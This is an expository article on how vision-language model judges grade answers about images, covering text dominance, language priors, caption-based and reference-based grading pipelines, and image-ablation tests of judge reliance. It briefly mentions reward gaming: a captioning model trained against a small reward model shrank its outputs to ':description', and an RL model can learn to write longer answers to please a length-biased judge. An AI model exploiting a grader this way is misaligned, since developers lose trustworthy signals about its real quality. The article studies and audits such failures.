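# Text dominance and language priors in multimodal answer grading

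## How models grade answers about images

A vision-language model (VLM) takes images and text as input and produces text. Developers use VLMs to answer questions about photographs, charts, documents and medical scans, and use the same or other VLMs to grade those answers. The grading model, called a judge, scores an answer or picks the better of two. Whether an answer about an image is correct depends on the image, but the text often determines the judge's verdict instead, a condition called text dominance.

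*When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing* (Zou, Sridhar and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which two models were asked to name the park in a photograph of a park bench. One answered that the name was not visible. The other gave a name and falsely claimed that it was inscribed on the bench. Human annotators preferred the first answer, but the judge model preferred the second, although it had the same photograph and grading instructions. When Zou and colleagues asked the judge the original question directly, with no candidate answers to grade, it correctly replied that nothing in the image indicated the park's name. The judge could therefore extract the relevant information from the photograph, but its verdict contradicted that information.

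### What a judge receives and returns

A judge usually receives the image, the question, one or more candidate answers, and instructions that list the criteria and specify the output format. Some pipelines add a reference answer, which is known or assumed to be correct. The judge outputs a verdict, often after a sentence or two of analysis.

*MLLM-as-a-Judge* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2024) is an early benchmark that covers three of the formats a verdict can take, using 4,414 pairs of an image and an instruction from 14 datasets. In pointwise scoring, the judge gives one answer a number, here from 1 to 5. In pairwise comparison, it picks the better of two answers to the same question, with or without the option of a tie. In ranking, it puts a batch of answers in order. GPT-4V, the strongest judge tested, matched the human choice on 77% of pairs without ties and 64% with them, while its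 scores from 1 to 5 correlated with human scores at only 0.49. Chen and colleagues concluded that models judge pairs better than they score or rank. Accuracy and correlation are on different scales, so this comparison is loose, and the models are long out of date. Several of the weaker judges gave almost every answer about a 4, so their scores did little to separate good answers from bad ones. Pairwise comparison without ties avoids this problem by forcing a choice, but the judge then has to pick a winner even when both answers are false.

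Some judges give a pointwise verdict as one of four labels, from "definitely incorrect" to "definitely correct", instead of a number. Researchers can then group these labels into accept and reject.

Most of the evidence about judges and images comes from pairs of answers. Zou and colleagues write the judge as a function *f*(*Q*, *I*, *y*ᶜ, *y*ʳ) of the question, the image, the answer that human annotators preferred and the answer they preferred less. The judge receives the two answers without these labels. Its accuracy is the share of examples on which *f* returns *y*ᶜ, so it measures agreement with the annotators.

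The simplest judge is a general-purpose VLM with grading instructions in its prompt and no special training in grading. Developers train a reward model, by contrast, on preference pairs, each of which consists of two answers to one question and a label for the better one. In the common design, which *DT2IT-MRM* (2026) calls discriminative, they attach a small output layer to a VLM so that it returns a single number and no explanation. This takes little compute to run, but the grading is hard to inspect. The standard version also scores each answer in a separate pass, so the model never compares two answers directly, as *You Only Judge Once* (2026) points out. The distinction between prompted judges and reward models is now less clear because developers also train generative reward models, which grade in writing. In the procedure *MSRL* (2026) describes, the model receives a task description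 and both answers, writes an evaluation, and ends with a label for the answer it prefers. Training pulls this label towards the human label.

An auditor may find different sources of error in prompted judges and reward models. A prompted judge has habits from its general training, which the prompt's wording may improve or worsen. A reward model has also learned whatever distinguished the preferred answers from the others in its training pairs, and some of those differences may be in phrasing.

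### Where the grades go

A benchmark reports the average grade of a model's answers as the model's score. A system that generates several answers can keep the one with the highest grade. *A Low Grounding Score Is Not an Ungrounded Judge* (Khanbayov and Kurban, 2026) lists this kind of selection among the main uses of judges, along with filtering training data and supplying the reward that reinforcement learning trains a model to increase. Judges can also label preference pairs, which developers use to train other models, including reward models.

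How much a judge's bias matters depends on how its grades are used. A judge that favors long answers may still rank a set of models correctly if they all write at similar length. In reinforcement learning, the same bias rewards longer answers, so the model being trained can learn to write them.

### Language priors in visual question answering

*VQA* (Agrawal, Lu and colleagues, 2015) defined visual question answering as the task of answering an ordinary-language question about an image in ordinary language. Its dataset held about 250,000 images and 760,000 questions. Many of the answers were only a few words long, so a script could mark them. Modern VLMs write paragraph-length answers by default, and much of the reason for using a model as a judge is that a script can't mark those answers the same way.

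By 2016 it was clear that a model could do well on multiple-choice questions about images without the image. In *Revisiting Visual Question Answering Baselines*, Jabri, Joulin and van der Maaten (2016) built a model that took an image, a question and a candidate answer and predicted whether the answer was right, which is essentially pointwise judging. They tested it on Visual7W, a dataset of four-choice questions where guessing earns 25%. The full model reached 67.1%, and a version that received only the candidate answers reached 52.9%.

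Chao, Hu and Sha (2017), in *Being Negative but Constructively*, explained how a model can pick correct answers without seeing the image. The annotators who wrote the wrong options saw the question and the right answer but not the image, and they used different phrases from those that tended to be right answers. On average, a correct answer appeared 7.2 times as a wrong option elsewhere in the training data, compared with 10.7 expected by chance. A rule that counts how often each phrase has been right and how often wrong scored 48.7%. People given the question and options but no image scored 36.4%, far below the 58.2% of a model with the same information, so the model's advantage is unlikely to have come from common sense about which answers are plausible. It had learned which phrases tended to be right or wrong in that dataset. When Jabri and colleagues trained a similar model on a different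 dataset and moved it to Visual7W, its score fell from 58.5% to 41.1%.

Questions, like multiple-choice options, can give away the answer without the image. A language prior is an expectation about the answer that a model has from the text alone. *Making the V in VQA Matter* (Goyal, Khot and colleagues, 2016) reports that in the VQA dataset, "tennis" is the correct answer to 41% of the questions that begin "What sport is", and answering "yes" to every question that begins "Do you see a" scores 87%. The people who wrote the questions were looking at the images, and few people ask about a clock tower unless there is one in the picture. A model given only the question scored 48.2 on the dataset, and the same design given the image as well scored 54.4. Goyal and colleagues then collected, for most questions, a second, similar image with a different answer. Without retraining, the best model at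 the time dropped from 60.4 to 54.2 on this balanced set.

There is a reason to expect the habit in any model that learns this way, and Ahmed, Miah and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline*, state it formally. Training lowers a loss that measures how surprising the correct answer is to the model. The best model that uses the image *V* gets the loss down to H(*A* | *Q*, *V*), the uncertainty that remains about the answer *A* given both question and image. The best model that ignores the image gets it down to H(*A* | *Q*). The gap between them is

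H(*A* | *Q*) − H(*A* | *Q*, *V*) = I(*A*; *V* | *Q*),

the information that the image adds about the answer for someone who already has the question. Where questions give away their answers, this is close to zero, and the loss can barely tell the two models apart. More data of the same kind does not help. How large the gap is in practice varies enormously: across the ten domains that Ahmed and colleagues tested, from chest radiographs to video frames, the image added anything from 1 to 77 percentage points of accuracy.

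Larger models still rely on text when answering questions about images. *Mirage* (Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues, 2026) tested four leading models of late 2025, including Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.1, on six benchmarks with the images removed and without telling the models. On average, they kept 70–80% of the accuracy they had with images. That figure is not corrected for chance, so some of it reflects lucky guesses. The result also depends heavily on the questions. *Do Vision-Language Models See or Guess?* (Singla, Garg and colleagues, 2026) withheld the images from six smaller open-weight models, and accuracy on its easiest set of questions fell from 40–69% to 5–9%. The two studies used different models and different questions, so their results do not contradict each other, but the 70–80% figure needs checking before anyone applies it to a new question set.

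### What grading adds

A judge is the same kind of model as the one that answers, and it has the same priors. It also has more text to rely on than an answering model without an image, because it sees the answers as well as the question. These answers differ in length, fluency, confidence and detail regardless of what the image shows.

The instructions given to judge models tend to make text dominance worse. Judge prompts often list "accuracy, helpfulness, relevance, depth, and level of detail" as criteria. Zou and colleagues observe that accuracy requires the image, while a judge can assess the other four from the text. They group those four under informativeness, which is how far an answer goes beyond a minimal reply by adding detail, explanation or context. To test whether informativeness can be judged without the image, they gave GPT-4o only the question and both answers and had it pick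 the more informative one. Human annotators did the same for 100 pairs from each of two benchmarks. They agreed with GPT-4o on 91% and 94% of the pairs, which suggests that informativeness can be graded quite consistently from text alone.

This division is slightly too simple. An invented park name is unhelpful, and a judge needs the photograph to tell that it is invented. But the stock formula includes no instruction to put accuracy first, or to count a false detail against an answer rather than for it. In another of Zou and colleagues' cases, the judge, Phi-4-multimodal, compared two descriptions of a cat lying on a laptop. It marked down the plainer one partly for leaving out the laptop's silver colour. The laptop is black, and the same model called it black in its own description.

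Extra text can sway a judge even when the answer stays the same. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges*, showed 14 model judges an image, a question and a short answer, sometimes with an ordinary explanation attached. The judges rejected 42.4% of wrong answers without an explanation and 29.7% of the same answers with one, although they had the image both times. They also rejected fewer correct answers, so on average the explanation made them more lenient without clearly changing how well they distinguished correct answers from wrong ones. But two of the newer judges, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Luna, rejected more of the wrong answers when an explanation was attached.

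### Predictable labels, unused images and wrong verdicts

Three claims about judge models need separate evidence: that a dataset's labels can be predicted from the text, that a judge does not use the image, and that its verdict is wrong. Complaints about blind judges often conflate them.

Zou and colleagues found that humans preferred the less informative answer in only 32% of pairs in the pairwise part of the *MLLM-as-a-Judge* benchmark. A rule that always picks the more informative answer would therefore score about 68% without seeing the image, while GPT-4o scored 66% with it. This comparison reflects poorly on the benchmark, but it does not by itself show that GPT-4o follows the rule.

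Researchers have already had this argument about text inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence, the premise, supports another, the hypothesis. Models given only the hypothesis do suspiciously well. In *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*, Srikanth and Rudinger (2022) got 70% that way on a standard dataset, against 91% with both sentences. They then rewrote the context in 600 examples so that the correct label changed, but left the sentence that had given the label away as it was. A model trained on the full input got the new label right 75–90% of the time on every kind of edit except one, where it got 42%, which suggests that it mostly did not rely on that sentence alone. *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals* (2023) extended the test to more tasks and datasets and concluded that models given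 the full input may still rely on only part of it, depending on the task and the data.

Finding out whether a judge uses the image requires testing that particular judge. Researchers can remove or change the image, keep the text the same, and check whether the verdicts change. Khanbayov and Kurban warn that if a verdict stays the same after the image is edited, it may mean only that the model did not detect the edit.

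Whether a judge relies on the image is a separate question from whether its verdicts are correct. A judge that ignores the image is still right whenever the richer answer is also the true one, and a judge that relies on the image can misread a digit. Khanbayov and Kurban describe an extreme case, a judge that always returns the opposite of the truth, so its verdicts follow the image perfectly but are never correct. The human labels used to identify errors are also sometimes wrong. Zou and colleagues found so many mistakes in the two benchmarks they used that they first corrected the data by hand. In one example, the annotators had preferred an answer that counted 27 flags to one that said there were too many to count, although the picture plainly shows far more than 27.

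The judge's verdict on the park bench photograph was wrong. The judge may have ignored the photograph, or it may have processed the bare bench and still given more weight to an answer with a name in it. One pair is not enough to tell which happened, so the test would need many pairs, each graded once with its image and once without.

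## Choosing what the judge sees: the image, a caption or a reference answer

The judge in the park bench case had the photograph and still chose the wrong answer. Some developers replace the image with text, either a caption that describes the image in general terms or a reference answer to the specific question.

### The options and what they cost

A judge that receives the image has to find the relevant detail itself, and the wording of the answers may still influence its grade more than that detail does. In a caption-then-judge pipeline, the judge grades from a caption without seeing the image, so a cheaper text-only model can do the grading. A judge given a reference answer and no image only has to decide whether the answer being graded agrees with the reference.

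Developers also combine these inputs. *VCap* (2026), a method for training models to write captions, gives its judge both the image and a reference caption, with instructions to treat the image as the truth and the caption as "auxiliary context". Any prompt that supplies two accounts of the same scene needs an instruction like this, because the accounts will sometimes conflict.

Text is appealing largely because it takes less computation to process than an image. In *VisionThink*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2025) count 2,678 tokens, the units in which a model processes its input, for one smartphone photo of 2,048 by 1,024 pixels. They train a VLM by reinforcement learning and sample 16 answers to each question. A judge that received such a photo with every answer would process about 43,000 image tokens per question, unless the system stored the processed image and reused it. A captioner processes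 the image once, and the judge can reuse the caption for every answer to every question about that image. A reference answer needs no image processing, but somebody has to write it, so this option takes the least work when the dataset already contains one.

The earliest pipelines that used GPT-4 to grade answers about images had to describe the images to it, because its public version accepted only text in 2023 (Sun, Shen and colleagues, *Aligning Large Multimodal Models with Factually Augmented RLHF*, 2023).

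### Grading LLaVA from written descriptions

Liu, Li and colleagues (2023) introduced LLaVA, an early open VLM, in *Visual Instruction Tuning* and used GPT-4 to grade it. They paired each image with a written description and a question. LLaVA answered the question from the image, and GPT-4 answered it from the description to give a rough upper bound on performance. GPT-4 then received the question, the description and both answers. It scored each answer from 1 to 10 based on its helpfulness, relevance, accuracy and level of detail, and explained its scores. Liu and colleagues reported LLaVA's score as a percentage of GPT-4's.

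"Visual Instruction Tuning" tests LLaVA on two question sets, with GPT-4 grading the answers from a text description of each image. The first set used 30 images from a standard dataset, described by existing captions and the coordinates of boxes around labelled objects. GPT-4 had written the questions from the same kind of material, so the descriptions were likely to contain what the questions asked about. The second set used 24 images, including memes, paintings and sketches, for which people wrote detailed descriptions. LLaVA scored 85.1% on the first set and 67.3% on the second. When GPT-4 graded one batch of LLaVA's answers to the second set three times, the overall score had a standard deviation of only 0.3 points. The judge was consistent, but it could still make the same mistake every time if a description left out a relevant fact.

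Even the handwritten descriptions have gaps. One describes an open refrigerator containing a large non-fat yogurt, a small blueberry yogurt and another small yogurt of unknown brand and flavor. When asked whether the fridge contains strawberry yogurt, LLaVA answered yes. Liu and colleagues count this as a failure because the fridge holds yogurt and strawberries but no strawberry yogurt. A judge with only the description can't establish that, since the third yogurt might be strawberry.

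Sun and colleagues trained a later version of LLaVA on human preferences, and it exceeded the upper bound. It scored about 110% on the questions that required complex reasoning, which means GPT-4 rated the model's answers above its own. They also observed that this kind of training makes answers longer, that automated judges may favor long answers, and that longer answers from VLMs tend to contain more hallucinations, which are statements that the image does not support. GPT-4 judged from a description of the image, so it could check an added detail only if the description covered it.

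*OPERA* (2023) used the same workaround to grade long image descriptions sentence by sentence. GPT-4 received written annotations of the objects in the image and marked any sentence that deviated from them in quantity, color, location, activity or direction. That rule is clear when a sentence conflicts with the annotations, but much less so when it mentions something the annotators never wrote down.

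### MMHal-Bench: object lists and human answers

Sun and colleagues also built MMHal-Bench, a set of 96 questions that measures how often VLMs hallucinate. They designed the questions so that an early LLaVA model would get them wrong. GPT-4, still without images, received the question, the model's answer, a list of the object types in the image, and a human-written answer. According to *Attention Reallocation* (2025), it rated the model's answer from 0 to 6 for informativeness, hallucination and logical analysis. In one example from the grading prompt, the listed objects are a lynx and a cat, and the human answer is that two cats are visible. An answer that there is one cat counts as a hallucination.

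Sun and colleagues found that GPT-4 and human judges agreed in 94% of cases on whether answers from two VLMs contained a hallucination. In *Understanding Alignment in Multimodal LLMs* (2024), researchers compared two models on the benchmark by hand and disagreed with GPT-4's score in 21 of 96 cases. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because the first covers only the presence of a hallucination and the second covers the score. The researchers also found that GPT-4 sometimes marked entirely correct answers as hallucinations because they contained more detail than the reference. More capable models are likely to give such answers more often, so a text-only judge that passed its checks on one generation of models needs to be checked again on the next.

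In two of the disputed cases, GPT-4 wrongly flagged one answer as a hallucination and missed a hallucination in the other. Asked how many people were in an image, a model answered that there were four, "a man, a woman, and two children". The human answer was that there were four people, and the object list included "girl" and "person" but no man or second child. GPT-4 called the model's answer a hallucination and gave it 1 out of 6. The other question asked for a comparison of two views of a backpack, one of the inside and one of the outside. The model described a top view and a side view. GPT-4 missed the invented side view and gave the answer a 4.

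To reduce such errors, *Understanding Alignment in Multimodal LLMs* gave GPT-4o the image along with the same text, and kept the prompt and the scale. This changed some conclusions. The text-only judge gave a version of LLaVA with extra training on preference pairs a score of 2.83, below the 2.95 it gave the same model without that training. With the image, GPT-4o gave them 3.10 and 2.75, so the training appeared to help rather than harm. The image may not account for the whole reversal, because the judge model also changed and the set had only 96 questions.

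The text-based prompt is still in use. *CHASD* (2026) graded its MMHal-Bench answers with it, now with GPT-4o as the judge. *SHIELD* (2025) had to regrade its baseline with a newer GPT-4 because OpenAI had deprecated the version the benchmark originally used. Scores from different years can therefore come from different judges, and differences between them may partly reflect the change of judge.

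### Scoring answers about videos from captions

Video strengthens the case for captions, because a judge would otherwise have to process many frames for every answer. Zhang, Gui and colleagues (2024), in *Direct Preference Optimization of Video Large Multimodal Models from Language Model Reward*, used a caption-then-judge pipeline to produce preference pairs for training a video model:

1. They took ten evenly spaced frames from each of 900,000 videos, and GPT-4V, a version of GPT-4 that accepts images, wrote a detailed caption from the frames.
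2. ChatGPT read 80,000 of the captions and wrote three questions with reference answers for each.
3. The video model answered 20,000 of these questions six times each.
4. For each of the 120,000 answers, ChatGPT received the question, the reference answer, the caption and the model's answer. It wrote an explanation and then gave a score from 1 to 5.
5. For each question, Zhang and colleagues paired a random answer that scored 3 or more with a random answer that scored less. They dropped questions whose answers all fell on one side, which left about 17,000 pairs.

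They put the cost at under $20, with ChatGPT at $1.50 per million tokens and GPT-4V at $30. The total looks too low. At ChatGPT's price, $20 bought about 13 million tokens, or 110 for each of the 120,000 answers, and a detailed caption with grading instructions would take more than that. The total also can't include the captions, which GPT-4V wrote at the higher price. The twentyfold difference in price per token is more useful than the total, although both prices are from early 2024.

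To check the caption-based scores, Zhang and colleagues sampled 600 videos, each with one question and two answers, one of which ChatGPT had preferred. GPT-4V graded the same answers from the video frames under the same guidelines. Both answers received a grade for 490 of the videos. The two models' scores had a correlation of 0.47. More than 75% of ChatGPT's scores were within 1.31 points of GPT-4V's on a five-point scale, which for whole-number scores means equal or one point apart. Excluding ties, the two judges preferred the same answer in just over 70% of cases, compared with 50% expected by chance. GPT-4V's scores averaged 3.5 and ChatGPT's averaged 2.9.

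Zhang and colleagues describe this as cautious support for their method, but even that may overstate the evidence. The two judges differed in both model and input, so the comparison cannot show how much of the disagreement came from the captions. Parts of the set-up also made agreement more likely. GPT-4V wrote the captions, so any mistake it made in interpreting the frames could affect both sets of scores in the same way. ChatGPT wrote the questions from the captions, so the captions almost certainly covered what the questions were about. A developer who captions images before receiving users' questions cannot count on this. GPT-4V is also a weak standard, since its scores agreed only moderately with human ones in the benchmark by Chen and colleagues.

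The scores were still useful. Training on the pairs raised the video model's average accuracy on three benchmarks from 62.7% to 70.8%, although ChatGPT also graded those benchmarks.

Developers still build pipelines in which a text-only model works from a caption. In *SafeCap* (2026), such a model answers a question from a generated caption. Two text judges then rate the answer, one for how well it addresses the question and one for risk. The first judge's instructions mention only the question and the answer, so it cannot check whether the answer is true. *CapRL* (2025) and its successor *CapRL++* (2026) also have a text-only model answer multiple-choice questions from a caption, but they grade the caption by how many the model gets right.

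An auditor can use this procedure to test a caption-then-judge pipeline. If a text-only model can't answer a question from the caption, a text-only judge can't reliably grade answers to that question. The test needs questions that a model can't guess without the image, and *CapRL* filters its questions for this reason.

### Why a caption loses information

A judge that sees the image can use it directly, along with the question and the answer. In a caption-then-judge pipeline, the judge gets a caption instead, so the image affects the verdict only through the caption. If two images have the same caption, the judge must give both the same verdict for the same question and answer, whatever the images show. If the judge's output varies from run to run, each verdict is equally likely for both images.

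Suppose one photograph shows a red mug on a desk and another shows a blue one, and the captioner describes both as "a laptop and a mug on a wooden desk". The question is what color the mug is, and the candidate answers are "red" and "blue". The judge reads identical text in both cases, so it picks the same answer twice and is wrong once. Because the caption doesn't mention the mug's color, the judge can choose only by the wording of the answers. If one answer reads "blue, with a thin white rim and a small chip in the handle", a judge that favors informative answers will probably choose it for both photographs.

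The same measure of information that describes language priors also describes this loss. Let *T* stand for whether the answer is true. If the captioner works only from the image, then

I(*T*; *c*(*V*) | *Q*, *y*) ≤ I(*T*; *V* | *Q*, *y*).

The caption can contain at most as much information as the image about whether the answer is true. It contains as much only if it keeps every relevant detail. A captioner who has read the question can try to include those details, while one who writes a general description has to guess which will matter.

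A wrong caption can make the judge prefer a wrong answer. Suppose a photograph shows three dogs, one partly hidden behind a sofa, and the caption is "two dogs beside a sofa". If one answer is "three" and the other is "two", a careful judge that sees only the caption will choose "two". A more capable text model does not help, because it will follow the caption at least as closely. If the model that wrote the answer tends to miss the same things as the captioner, the pipeline will repeatedly reward their shared mistakes.

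These errors can lower accuracy even when the judge reads the caption perfectly. Suppose the caption states the deciding fact correctly for 80% of pairs, omits it for 15%, and gets it wrong for 5% in a way that favors the false answer. A judge that reads perfectly and guesses at random when the fact is missing will be right on 87.5% of pairs. If the false answer is usually more detailed, and this leads the judge to choose it in two thirds of the cases where the fact is missing, accuracy falls to 85%.

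All of this limits what an ideal judge could know. A real VLM may also miss a plainly visible detail, or detect it but give it too little weight. Such a judge might do better with a good caption or reference answer than with the image, but that has to be tested.

### Replacing the image with a description, or with nothing

Chen and colleagues tested judges without the image on about a tenth of their benchmark: 612 answers to score, 425 pairs to compare and 110 batches to rank. They gave each judge either a detailed description written by GPT-4V or nothing in place of the image, then compared the judges' verdicts with human ones.

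| Judge | Score correlation, description | Score correlation, nothing | Pair accuracy without ties, description | Pair accuracy without ties, nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4V | 0.435 | 0.299 | 0.878 | 0.868 |
| Gemini | 0.120 | 0.108 | 0.785 | 0.758 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.154 | 0.223 | 0.591 | 0.644 |
| Mixtral-8x7b | 0.054 | 0.151 | 0.543 | 0.731 |
| LLaMA2-70b | 0.060 | 0.126 | 0.550 | 0.537 |

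In Chen and colleagues' table, the scores of all three text-only models (GPT-3.5, Mixtral and LLaMA2) correlated less well with human scores when the models had the description. Two of them also did worse on pairs, with Mixtral dropping from 73% to 54%. These results contradict the paper's claim that text-only models judge much better with descriptions. The paper cites a correlation of 0.435 for this claim, but that figure is for GPT-4V, which is not a text-only model.

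They also point out that GPT-4V's 87.8% on pairs with a description exceeds what VLM judges normally achieve with the image, but this sample was probably easier. GPT-4V scored 86.8% on it with neither image nor description, against 77.3% with images on the full benchmark, and removing the image is unlikely to have made the model nine points more accurate.

We can't infer anything about the effect of descriptions from the one-point gap between 87.8% and 86.8%. GPT-4V returned a verdict on all 425 pairs when it had a description but on only 355 when it had just the question and the two answers, so the two figures cover different pairs. With 355 pairs, an accuracy near 87% has a standard error of almost 2 points, and leaving out ties makes it larger. The question and answers alone were enough for GPT-4V to match the human choice on most of these pairs, so a test on them could hardly have revealed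 what a description adds.

GPT-4V's scores for single answers are more informative because the rise in correlation from 0.299 to 0.435 covers about 600 answers and is harder to attribute to chance. The description may have helped more there because a judge scoring one answer alone can't compare it with another to see which one hedges or gives more detail. The models are too old for these numbers to predict what a current judge would do.

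### When a reference answer is enough

A caption fails when it omits the fact needed to grade the answer. A reference answer states that fact, so it avoids this problem for many questions. If the question is what total a chart shows and the reference is "48.2", the judge can grade "about 48" as close and "84.2" as wrong without the chart.

*HallusionBench* (2023) is an early example in which every reference answer was "yes" or "no". GPT-4 received the question, the reference and the model's answer, and decided whether the two answers conflicted. Its verdicts varied somewhat between runs, even at the setting meant to make them repeatable, so the benchmark's creators graded everything three times and averaged the results.

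Yang and colleagues argue that a text-only judge is better than a VLM for this kind of grading, as well as cheaper. Their judge receives the question, the reference answer and the model's answer. They prompt it to accept synonyms, paraphrases and unit conversions, and it returns 1 for correct or 0 for incorrect. They chose two values instead of a finer scale to leave less room for misjudgment. They report that text models judged more accurately than VLMs and hallucinated less, but give no figures for that comparison. They also report that people checked 1,000 of the judge's verdicts and found no errors. If those verdicts were a random sample, the true error rate is very likely below 0.3%.

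Current work follows the same design as *VisionThink* (2025). *Describe, Don't Ask* (2026) first applies a strict rule to each answer and sends only the answers that the rule can't parse to a language model. A manual check of 400 of the model's verdicts found all of them correct. On one benchmark, the model is told that it does not see the image and must not judge whether the answer is right. It only extracts the final answer from the response, which is then compared separately with the correct one. Limiting the model's role in this way gives it few opportunities to favor fluent or detailed writing.

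Giving the judge the image does not guarantee better grades. When *CapRL++* used a small VLM reward model to grade captions during training, the reward model scored short captions higher, so the captions shrank until the model being trained wrote only ":description".

The most obvious weakness of grading against references is that a reference can be wrong, and a judge given only the reference has no way to tell. *Understanding Alignment in Multimodal LLMs* reviewed 100 answers marked as errors on POPE, a yes/no benchmark, and found the reference wrong or disputable in about 20. The sample contained only apparent errors, so the 20% rate doesn't apply to POPE as a whole. But as models make fewer real mistakes, bad references account for a growing share of the apparent errors that remain.

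References also cover only what the question asked. If the reference is "three dogs" and the answer is "three dogs, one of them wearing a red collar", the judge can confirm the number but not the collar. *VisionThink* instructs its judge to reject answers to open-ended questions that introduce factual inaccuracies, but without the image the judge can detect only those that conflict with the reference or common knowledge. It has to either accept all the details it can't verify or reject them all. Rejecting them can lead to scores like the 1 out of 6 for "a man, a woman, and two children".

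### A rule for leaving out the image

A developer can leave out the image if the text given to the judge contains every fact the grade depends on and there is good reason to trust that text. A question with one short answer that somebody has checked against the image usually meets both conditions. The judge needs the image to grade a description of a photograph, because any sentence in the description might be false and no reference covers every possible claim. It also needs the image to compare two long answers, even with a good caption, because one answer may be better due to a detail that the captioner had no reason to mention.

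Before building a judge, a developer can easily test whether text alone is enough to grade a dataset. A person grades a sample of items from exactly the text that the judge would receive and marks the items that the text does not settle. They then check the other verdicts against the images and count the errors. If there are almost no unsettled items and almost no errors, a text-only judge is cheaper and possibly more accurate than one that sees the image. If only a few items are unsettled, the developer can add a third verdict, "cannot tell from the text", and send those items to a judge that has the image.

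## Removing the image and comparing the judge's accuracy

A judge that receives the image may still grade from the text. An auditor can test for this by withholding the image and counting how many more labels the judge gets wrong. The test requires only a set of labelled pairs and two runs of the judge. A small loss of accuracy is easy to misread, though, because it can come from the judge, the benchmark or chance.

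### Running the comparison

The two runs should differ in the image and in nothing else:

1. Choose pairs of answers with trustworthy labels, and fix the set before running anything.
2. Fix the model version, the sampling settings and the prompt. Keep the prompt's wording in the blind run even where it mentions an image, because a new prompt would be a second change.
3. Grade every pair in both answer orders, with and without the image.
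4. Do both runs in the same session, and save every verdict, including refusals.
5. Subtract the blind accuracy from the accuracy with the image.

A judge's choices can change with the order of the options, and its accuracy can change between runs. *VisionQ* (Vu, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) tested judges on questions where the options are images, and reshuffled the options. Six judges picked the same image in every order on only 20% to 65% of the questions. One, Gemma-4-26B-A4B, scored 48.5% in the benchmark's main results and 53.7% when Vu and colleagues reran it for their control experiments. An old score with the image is therefore a poor baseline for a new score without it.

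Refusals can create an accuracy gap even when the image doesn't help the judge. Suppose a blind judge declines to answer 10% of pairs and the script marks those as wrong. Guessing would have got half of them right, so the refusals alone add 5 percentage points to the gap. In an extreme case from *Same Reward, Different Skills* (2026), models that answered questions about images scored exactly zero when gray canvases replaced the images, because they gave default responses outside the set of allowed answers. The auditor should require a choice in the prompt and report any remaining refusals separately.

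Zou and colleagues call the difference between the two accuracies the image reliance score (IRS). In the notation introduced earlier, with *y*ᶜ as the answer that people preferred,

IRS = E[1{*f*(*Q*, *I*, *y*ᶜ, *y*ʳ) = *y*ᶜ}] − E[1{*f*(*Q*, *y*ᶜ, *y*ʳ) = *y*ᶜ}].

The expression 1{…} equals 1 when the judge picks the preferred answer and 0 when it does not, and E is the average over all pairs. A score of zero means the image made no difference to accuracy. A negative score means the judge was more accurate without the image.

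### Six judges on two benchmarks

Zou and colleagues ran the comparison on 7,756 pairs from MLLM-as-a-Judge and 1,247 pairs from VL-RewardBench, after correcting labelling errors by hand. VL-RewardBench draws on seven datasets, includes many questions designed to provoke hallucinations, and contains only cases in which several small VLMs had made errors. The table gives accuracy in percent and the IRS in percentage points.

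| Judge (release year) | MLLM-as-a-Judge, blind | MLLM-as-a-Judge, image | IRS | VL-RewardBench, blind | VL-RewardBench, image | IRS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (2024) | 65.46 | 66.45 | 0.99 | 57.92 | 61.12 | 3.20 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash (2025) | 64.94 | 66.92 | 1.98 | 53.71 | 56.25 | 2.54 |
| Llama 3.2 Vision 90B (2024) | 62.46 | 65.28 | 2.82 | 55.44 | 59.46 | 4.02 |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B (2023) | 53.32 | 56.21 | 2.89 | 42.63 | 44.76 | 2.13 |
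| LLaVA-1.6-34B (2024) | 59.96 | 58.95 | −1.01 | 46.31 | 48.83 | 2.52 |
| LLaVA-OneVision-1.5-8B (2025) | 65.48 | 65.35 | −0.13 | 54.13 | 56.01 | 1.88 |

On MLLM-as-a-Judge, no judge gained as much as 3 points of accuracy from the image, and two did slightly better without it. On VL-RewardBench, every judge gained from the image, but by less than 5 points. Zou and colleagues also split MLLM-as-a-Judge by source dataset for three of the judges, and in most datasets accuracy was about the same with and without the image.

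The conclusion that judges are nearly blind to images fits GPT-4o's results on MLLM-as-a-Judge better than it fits the VL-RewardBench results. Random guessing gets 50% of pairs right, so the useful measure is how far a judge scores above 50%. On MLLM-as-a-Judge, GPT-4o scored 16.5 points above 50% with the image and 15.5 without it, so the image supplied about 6% of the lead. On VL-RewardBench, its lead was 11.1 points with the image and 7.9 without it, so the image supplied 29%. For Llama 3.2, the VL-RewardBench figure is 42%. These judges gained little accuracy from the images, but on VL-RewardBench they didn't gain much from the text either.

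Two of the LLaVA models scored below 50% on VL-RewardBench with or without the image. LLaVA-1.5-13B's blind score of 42.6% on 1,247 pairs is about five standard errors below chance, so the text was strongly biasing it toward the wrong answers. Blind accuracy well below 50% is therefore a sign of text dominance, just as accuracy well above 50% is.

### Corrected and spoiled verdicts

Out of *n* pairs, let *c* be the number on which the image turns a wrong verdict into a right one, and *s* the number on which it turns a right verdict into a wrong one. The remaining pairs add the same amount to both accuracies and cancel in the subtraction, so

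IRS = (*c* − *s*)/*n*.

When the judge must pick one of two answers, every changed verdict is either corrected or spoiled, so the share of changed verdicts is (*c* + *s*)/*n*. The gap in accuracy cannot be larger than this share, but it can be much smaller. Khanbayov and Kurban prove the same bound for a judge that sees one fixed picture in place of every image.

Two judges can both have an IRS of 1 point, meaning the image raises their accuracy by 1 point, yet react to images very differently. Suppose each grades 1,000 pairs. The image corrects 10 of the first judge's verdicts and spoils none, so this judge hardly reacts to images. The image corrects 105 of the second judge's verdicts and spoils 95. The second judge reacts to images on a fifth of the pairs but gains almost nothing from them, perhaps because it misreads them. A prompt to pay closer attention to the image might help the first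 judge, while the second probably needs to perceive images more accurately.

GPT-4o's accuracy on MLLM-as-a-Judge differs by 0.99 points with and without the image, a net difference of 77 correct verdicts out of 7,756. The image could have changed 77 verdicts or 2,000 and produced the same gap, because the verdicts it corrects and the verdicts it makes wrong cancel out.

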